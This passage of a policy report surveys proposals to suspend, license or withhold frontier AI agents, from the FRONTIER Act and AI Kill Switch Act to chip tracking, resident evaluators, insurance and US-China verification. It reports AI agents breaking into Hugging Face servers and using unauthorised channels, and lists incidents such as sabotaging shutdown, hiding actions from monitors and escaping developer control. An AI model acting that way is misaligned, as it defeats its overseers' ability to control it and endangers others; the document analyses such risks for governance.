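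The verification organisation cannot block a release, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

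The Secretary can issue a provisional order quickly, on a preliminary judgement. If the developer asks for a hearing, the bill gives the Secretary "the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Unless the Secretary makes a new finding to renew it, the model can return to use within 135 days of the provisional order. Anyone who ignores an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

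The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a material chance of disaster. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary act on a chance that exists today even if the disaster would be years away. A court might well give "imminent" its everyday meaning instead.

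*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, notes that the bill makes companies report far more than the government can act on. Three of the four kinds of incident they must report, including loss of control of a model, need not involve any harm. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the Hugging Face break-in once it had good reason to believe that it had lost control. To suspend the model, the Secretary would have had to argue that the same behaviour could contribute to 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. That could be argued of agents that can break into company servers, but the break-in itself caused far less harm than that.

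The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so export controls like June's would be unenforceable if imposed for that reason. The bill would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The bill is still in committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

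### Shutting a model down, or asking a judge to

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran also introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, applies at an even later stage. It covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company sells access to them and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company must be able to stop such a system, cut off its users and shut it down altogether.

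The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. These incidents include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend, and causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day. If the company asks the Secretary to reconsider and gets no answer within five days, the order stands.

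The burden therefore moves to the developer once something has gone wrong, but the system stays in use until then. The list excludes incidents during structured testing, and Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, concludes that the Hugging Face break-in would not necessarily have triggered the law. The government could reply that the bill defines such testing as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that agents on another company's servers were no longer in one. Even then, the government would have had no power over a model that OpenAI used only internally, because the bill covers only systems that a company makes available to others.

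Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated in Congress in October, would require the most of the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Even then, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

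Anthropic's draft covers much the same harms as the FRONTIER Act, but it keeps the model in use while the department makes its case, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary suspends the model first and the developer challenges the decision afterwards. That difference could matter more than any of the thresholds when the evidence is uncertain and the danger may be growing daily. Anthropic has said it will rewrite some of the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

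Other proposals are less settled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In July Warner had separately proposed that the government's standards institute lead a process to test and verify models.

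### Bills that withhold first

Two American bills would prohibit release by default. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. CircleID's *U.S. Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems* reports that developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part and hand over safety information, and could not deploy a system until they had complied. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

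The bill requires developers to take part in the tests before release, but it sets no standard that a model has to meet. This makes it different from Bengio's rule, though the two sound similar. A developer could cooperate fully, get alarming results and still be free to deploy. However, the department would also have to propose a permanent system to Congress, and that system could include licences.

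OpenAI's plan of June 2026 has the same gap. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan's main requirement is that a federal testing centre evaluate a model before release, but the centre could not block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed regulator would therefore lead to more releases, the opposite of its effect under Bengio's rule.

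Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than Bengio did in 2023. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison.

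Unlike the permanent ban, the pause would end once the government had its agency running. Until then, even a developer with an excellent safety case would have to wait for Congress and the agency. The agency's review process might then work like Bengio's rule, depending on who had the burden of proof.

The ban could apply to current AI systems, although its sponsors present it as a ban on future ones. Their summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could cite that statement as evidence that the ban covers the model. Crowell & Moring's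 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a different test, with criteria such as the ability to speed up AI research or to get into secured systems without permission. Agents already in use have done both.

Crowell & Moring also reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Like the pause, the bill would withhold a whole class of systems until the government acted.

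### Where the rules stand

The last column of the table shows what each rule would do with a model when nobody can show that it is either safe or dangerous.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What can stop a model | A model about which little is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission, on grounds it has to establish | Goes on sale |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nothing in the law | Goes on sale with a report |
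| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nothing in the law | Goes on sale with a report |
| US export controls, as used in June | Lifted in July | A decision by the Commerce Department | Stays blocked until the department relents |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | An order by the Secretary of Commerce | Goes on sale |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | An order after an incident | Goes on sale |
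| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Goes on sale |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Failure to take part in federal testing | Goes on sale after testing |
| Sanders and Casar's plan | Introduced in both houses, according to Crowell & Moring | The law itself | Banned if superintelligent; other advanced AI waits for the new agency |

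None of the American bills has become law, and all will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a veto. In September President Trump dismissed the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. A strict federal rule is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless many Republicans change their minds.

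### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay that asks for more than Anthropic's draft bill does. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, lists five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier:

- They assess the risks before release, and also when they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally.
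- The government, or outsiders it has authorised, tests and audits the models, and can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator can extend the wait.
- A model that reaches a given level of ability has to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the regulator can block its training or use.

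The second principle puts the burden where the FRONTIER Act does, since somebody has to find that the risk is unacceptable. The fifth is closer to Bengio's rule. A regulator would have to show only that the model has a certain ability and lacks the safeguards that go with it, without having to predict a disaster. Amodei's outline does not specify whether the company would have to prove that its safeguards work. If the law required that, the most capable models would need approval by safety case.

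The waiting period gives researchers time to study a new model, but nobody has to prove that the model is safe or unsafe. When the period ends, the company may proceed regardless of what the researchers have learned, unless the regulator steps in. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waits are too short and would let AI progress speed up dramatically, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

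The same article includes a more basic objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. This is a good reason to doubt approvals, but it is an even stronger reason to doubt a rule that makes the government show danger. If nobody can tell, every model would be released under such a rule, and none would be released if developers had to show safety. Their objection is therefore an argument for a ban or a pause, both of which Amodei rejects as infeasible and undesirable.

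Anthropic announced with the essay that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wants to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it finds the improvements insufficient in January. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making the next one more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

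The January decision has the same form as Bengio's rule and applies it before training, as he asked in December 2023. Anthropic must satisfy itself that it is ready before it starts. But the company also sets the standard, judges the evidence and can change its mind.

Common Dreams reported that Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. The company had promoted only one federal bill, its October draft, which contained little of what the essay recommends. Amodei says he will make such a law one of his top priorities. Lawmakers could test that commitment by writing the essay's five principles into a bill and asking Anthropic to support it.

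### What the laboratories have promised

AI companies have promised to stop if they could not proceed safely. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes three of these promises. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous for their existing safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic said it would pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, if they outpaced its safety measures.

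In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy to drop the commitment to hold back even if its competitors did not. It cited competitive pressure, which supporters of a binding rule also point to.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, still requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys a model with a "high" level of a dangerous ability. At the "critical" level, it requires them during development too. But OpenAI may relax the requirements if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly announces the change and judges that the overall risk does not rise much.

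Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 comes closest to requiring an approved safety case before release. When a model reaches a critical level of ability, the company prepares a safety case and releases the model only if an internal governance body finds the case adequate. The developers must show that the model is safe, but the people who judge their case work for the same company.

These two frameworks promise to withhold some models until the company is satisfied with the safeguards. The promises cover only models that have crossed a threshold, so they rely heavily on tests that can miss or underestimate an ability. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company will sometimes hold back a finished model. But it did so after its tests had found problems, which is easier than holding back a model because the tests were inconclusive.

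In his November essay, Amodei made a broader promise. He believes that people can build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This reverses Bengio's rule, because the company would continue until it was convinced of the danger. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe development is possible or how he would find out if he were wrong.

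### How close any of this comes to Bengio's rule

The closest match in wording was a senator's social media post. On 12 September 2026, Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, wrote that GPT-6 Astra should be withdrawn from public use immediately if OpenAI could not "guarantee safety & effectively monitor" it, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). He pointed to earlier incidents with OpenAI's models and left it to the company to justify keeping Astra on sale, without offering to show that Astra was dangerous.

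No statute gave him the power to enforce the demand, which came nine days after the release. Its requirement to guarantee safety amounts to a ban, because no developer can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model. Its other standard, "effectively monitor", is one a company could try to show it meets, for instance by reporting how many planted cases of misbehaviour its monitors catch. On the same day, Ted Lieu asked Amodei for a narrower assurance, a certificate that Anthropic can turn off its models and agents now and in the future.

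Nothing in force matches Bengio's more detailed rule of December 2023, which covered training as well as deployment. The European code has a similar condition, but companies apply it themselves. Amodei's fifth principle could become such a rule if a law put the burden of proof on the company. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Their proposal specifies who would judge models and when, but not which side should prevail when the evidence is unclear.

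The word "autonomous" has almost disappeared from the debate since Bengio's first post. Lawmakers have defined what their rules cover by computing power, money and catastrophic harm, which are easier to write into a statute. The proposal most directly about agents is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September. It would ask the government's standards institute for guidelines on how organisations can find the agents on their systems, verify who built them and monitor what they do, but it would not withhold any agent.

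## How could the rule be enforced?

A law that withheld agents would work only if officials could detect violations and stop them in time. They would have several opportunities, because a company trains an agent and usually uses it internally before selling it. Officials would need different information at each stage, and different people could provide it.

### Training: chips and data centres

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments could therefore register each chip at the factory and require its owners to report where it goes.

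Data-centre owners could tell a regulator how customers use the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware controls by how close they are to practical use. Cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long, are usable now. Software has also recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

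A stronger control would be a meter inside each chip that stopped the chip when its licence ran out. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If the work started now, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and the end of 2034.

Chip controls can track the size of a training run, but not what the model learns to do or what scaffold a company later adds to it. Cohen and colleagues would therefore combine production controls with mandatory reporting. A regulator enforcing their ban on capable long-term planners would need to know who has a model that could become one, what further training the owner plans and which behaviour that training would reward. Most of this information can come only from the developer, so chip records would mainly help the regulator decide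 which developers to ask.

### Inside the company

A rule on external release would not cover agents that a company runs only internally, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders could not have foreseen that attack.

Nuclear power offers a model for closing this gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear plant in the country since 1978. A resident evaluator at an AI company could see which agents were running, what each could access, how the company had trained them and which security alerts its staff had closed. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, so an evaluator reading the network logs might have asked about them two months before the attack. But OpenAI's own staff did not prevent the attack, and an outsider might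 have missed the same signs.

A few evaluators could not read everything. One person spending 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files that the agents shared in July would need almost 15 working weeks. Scher suggests having an AI system screen a company's code and documents and pass only possible violations to the evaluators, which would also protect trade secrets. The evaluators would then have to make sure that nobody had tricked the system and that the system itself was not sabotaging the screening.

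Employees know more about a company's work than any visiting inspector, and they could be rewarded for reporting violations. The US financial regulator, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way, so that a company hiding a project would need several people willing to lie in writing.

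Some companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to a weaker version of this oversight. Under an accord with the Trump administration, they are to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired by the company is less independent than an inspector paid by the government, and neither can stop an agent without legal authority. Wiblin suggests that Congress could meanwhile question company staff under oath about the models they are training and any safety tests too embarrassing to publish. Congress would not need the president's signature to do this.

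### Release: what a licence would involve

Under American law, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. It cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. A law on AI agents could work the same way, so that an overworked regulator would delay sales but not supervised trials.

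The drug company runs the trials and pays for them, along with an application fee of more than $4 million. FDA staff do not repeat the trials, but they can reanalyse individual patients' results. For the web shop's bug-fixing agent, the equivalent would be the complete log of every trial repair, including the failures. An AI regulator could also run its own tests, which is much cheaper with software than with a drug.

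The FDA often finds safety problems with drugs after approving them, but the drugs are rarely withdrawn. A study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017, followed 222 treatments that the agency approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32 per cent) later received a safety notice or the agency's most serious warning, or were withdrawn. Only three were withdrawn. Cases in which a regulator wrongly keeps a good drug from patients are harder to count because nobody can identify the people it would have helped.

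A licence modelled on drug approval suits agents whose failures people can survive and correct. Withdrawing three drugs out of 222 is tolerable because doctors notice the harm and stop prescribing them, but the same failure rate would be far too high for agents that could cause an irreversible disaster.

The US Federal Aviation Administration lacks the staff to do all the checks for aircraft approval itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do many of them on its behalf. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX, and investigators of its two crashes criticised how the agency had supervised those employees. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate in the same way, since many of the people best able to judge an agent work for its developer.

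Licensing would also have to be faster than it is for drugs. If a review took ten months and a company finished a new model every four months, the company would have two successors ready before the first model got its licence. The regulator could save time by following each model from the start of training, so that only the last tests remained when training finished.

### After release: recall, reports and insurance

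A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can recall it by cutting off every customer at once, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June showed. But the web shop's agent may have created scheduled scripts, accounts and passwords that would keep working after the recall, and the shop's owner would need a complete log to find them.

A regulator has to learn about a problem before it can order a recall. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report safety-critical information to governments, among others. If a company could lose its licence over any honest report, it would have a reason not to look for incidents. American aviation avoids this by letting pilots report their own accidental mistakes to a system run by NASA, usually without a penalty.

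Liability gives the developer a reason to be careful even where no regulator is watching, but only up to the amount it can pay. Compulsory insurance raises that amount. American nuclear operators, for example, must carry $500 million of private insurance per site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident at any operator's site, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety.

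Insurers would also put a price on safeguards. If an insurer estimated that an agent had a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, the expected loss would be $2 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance could therefore save the developer about $1 million a year in premiums. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph propose measuring how agentic a system is separately from its intelligence. An insurer could base premiums on such a measure once it had enough claims to check that the measure predicted losses. Insurance could not cover human extinction, because no claimants or insurers would survive.

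### Models that anyone can download

Recall and customer licensing both fail for open-weight models, because anyone who has the parameters can add a scaffold and run the model as an agent. This takes little equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model fits on 13 of them, which a small firm can rent.

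How long a rule on the large developers would stay effective depends on how far open-weight models trail the best ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the test, and at about three months on average in October 2025. Defense One's 2026 report also described a gap of a few months. Three to nine months is a reasonable range for planning, though the gap varies between skills and may be wider for long agentic tasks than for standard tests.

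If large developers withheld an agent at the point of release and everyone else kept up the same pace, somebody would publish an equally capable model three to nine months later. Open-weight developers might slow down, because they learn partly from the leading models' answers, which would no longer be available. At half the pace, an equally capable model would appear after 6 to 18 months. That is enough time to test the agent thoroughly and repair the software it might attack, but probably not enough for research into a new kind of AI, such as Bengio's.

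To stay effective longer, the rule would have to cover the publication of model parameters. Even then, it would bind only developers within the country's reach. Officials could make hosting sites remove a forbidden model, but people who already had copies could share them. A ban on using the model would still affect banks and hospitals, which obey the law and keep records, but it would have much less effect on criminals.

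### Customers who build their own agents

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could enforce the rule more easily, because it sees every request. An agent built on the chatbot often produces a recognisable pattern, in which a program sends hundreds of requests in a row, each containing the result of the last command. The company could limit such traffic, check who the customer is and ask what the program can access.

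Customers can evade these checks. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one cloud company can split the work among several, or go to another country. A customer who needs 2,000 requests for a night's repairs could send 200 from each of ten accounts. Companies could catch this by sharing customer records, but customers would lose some privacy.

Banks, online shops and code repositories could help enforce the rule by refusing automated visitors that have no registered owner. This would limit what an unregistered agent could reach, though a hobbyist could still run one on a home computer.

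### Rivalry as a game

Opponents of withholding agents often argue that a rival country would go ahead with them anyway. This argument can be modelled as a game in which two countries each decide whether to hold back or race. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 10 points and its rival loses 10. In a catastrophe, each would lose 100. The table shows the expected results under two invented beliefs about the risk.

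| | Low risk: 2 per cent if one races, 5 per cent if both do | High risk: 15 per cent if one races, 20 per cent if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one races | Racer gains 8, rival loses 12 | Racer loses 5, rival loses 25 |
| Both race | Each loses 5 | Each loses 20 |

If both governments believe the risk is low, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and lose 5, although both would have preferred that neither did.

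If both countries believe the risk is high, each does best to hold back if the other does. But a country that expects its rival to race will race too, because it would lose 20 by racing and 25 by waiting. Restraint is therefore stable as long as each trusts the other to hold back. In general, racing alone stops being worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe exceeds the value of the lead divided by the loss from a catastrophe. In this example, that threshold is 10 per cent.

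Inspections can make restraint stable even when both governments think the risk is low. Suppose that when inspectors catch a government cheating in time, its rival starts racing too and imposes sanctions worth 3 points. The cheating government then loses 8 points instead of gaining 8, so it should expect to lose by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is above 50 per cent.

The game's result depends on what leaders believe about the risk, and President Trump has spoken like a player who thinks it is low. After meeting President Xi in September, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead and China wanted to stop its progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The game leaves out a lot, including companies that lobby their own governments and countries that never sign, but it shows why persuading leaders that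 the danger is real could matter as much as better inspection.

### Could two countries check each other?

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips at declared data centres straight away, but most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used. Ansari similarly concludes that the hardware controls a treaty would need most are the least developed.

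The rule would be harder to enforce at secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot facilities with about 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent by their cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 has cooling much like a hospital's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner deliberately hides the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. They also report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and they expect about a million would remain unaccounted for after a fuller search.

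At a typical 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them would reach the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a month, and the Californian threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in about ten months.

A given ability also takes less computing to reach as methods improve. Scher cites a finding that about half the new techniques behind the prominent models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100 chips. An agreement that did not restrict this research would have to keep lowering its computing limit, until the forbidden facilities were too small to find.

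Inspectors at declared sites would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher helped to write, would have them continuously monitor power, heat and network traffic, and would require the owner to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of each chip. Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups could answer users' questions but not train a large model together.

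Slow connections would not help enforce a ban on using agents, because chips that run an agent also mostly read and write text, and inspectors would have to know what the text was for. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use. Two countries could therefore verify a limit on training more easily than a promise to withhold agents. One approach Scher and Thiergart find promising is to keep the model's parameters from leaving a data centre and monitor that data centre closely.

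### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By mid-November neither had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow a warning, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

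Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement resembles a rule on autonomous agents, but it covers only military use. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

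The US-China talks have not produced any agreement to withhold civilian agents. The most relevant item is an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent expected the talks to include this exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If regulators in both countries came to trust the same tests, each could eventually accept the other's results.

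Meanwhile, the United States is using export controls on chips to stay ahead of China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese firms could rent them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Such controls can lengthen the American lead, but they also push China to make its own chips. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy, and thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If they catch up, any agreement will also need inspectors in Chinese factories.

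### Nuclear weapons and human cloning

Bengio did not work out his 2023 comparison with agreements on nuclear power and human cloning, and the two cases differ in instructive ways.

A treaty on agents could offer an exchange similar to that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, giving members access to AI services in return for inspections. Under the 1968 treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, accepted inspections and kept the right to civilian nuclear power. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of the treaty. AI chips also resemble enriched uranium, since both are scarce, hard to make and possible to count.

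The comparison with nuclear inspection fails once someone has trained a model, because anyone who steals the model can copy it in hours, which is impossible with uranium. Nuclear inspectors also work with a fixed quantity, treating 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas the computing needed for a dangerous agent keeps falling. Even with these advantages, the nuclear regime has had serious failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

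Human cloning is a case of restraint with hardly any inspection. In 1997 scientists announced the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, a sheep. Many countries then banned human cloning, although the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005 and the United States has no federal ban. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. As with leading AI, the few people who had the skills also had reputations to lose. Scher expects criminal penalties and stigma to matter for AI too, and guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

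But cloning a person offers little profit and no military advantage, so countries gave up almost nothing by banning it. Agents, by contrast, already do paid work for many businesses, and governments want them for defence. The cloning ban is a better precedent for banning a kind of agent that nobody depends on yet.

### What one country could enforce alone

The United States could do more to enforce the rule than any other country. Many of the leading developers are American, so it could require licences for large training runs, place evaluators inside the companies, forbid internal use and block sales. It could also limit other countries' access to chips, though it would need help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and others to keep control of chipmaking.

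Whether the United States could act alone without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. Trump put the lead at a year to 18 months, though he has a political reason to overstate it. If he is right, the United States could withhold its best agents for six months and still be at least six months ahead. If the lead is only a few months, as the estimates for open-weight models suggest, the same delay could eliminate it.

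A withheld agent would also have to be protected from theft. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models' parameters, in which case a delay would hold back only the model's owner. Congress could require better security before companies train anything more powerful, which would not need foreign cooperation.

The European Union could keep an agent off its market, but it has little power over what a company in California trains or uses internally. A smaller country could still forbid unproven agents in its banks, hospitals and power grid, where its inspectors already have access.

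No country could stop a developer abroad from publishing a capable model, or stop all its own residents from downloading it. A country that withheld agents would also have to defend its computers against agents that other countries allowed.
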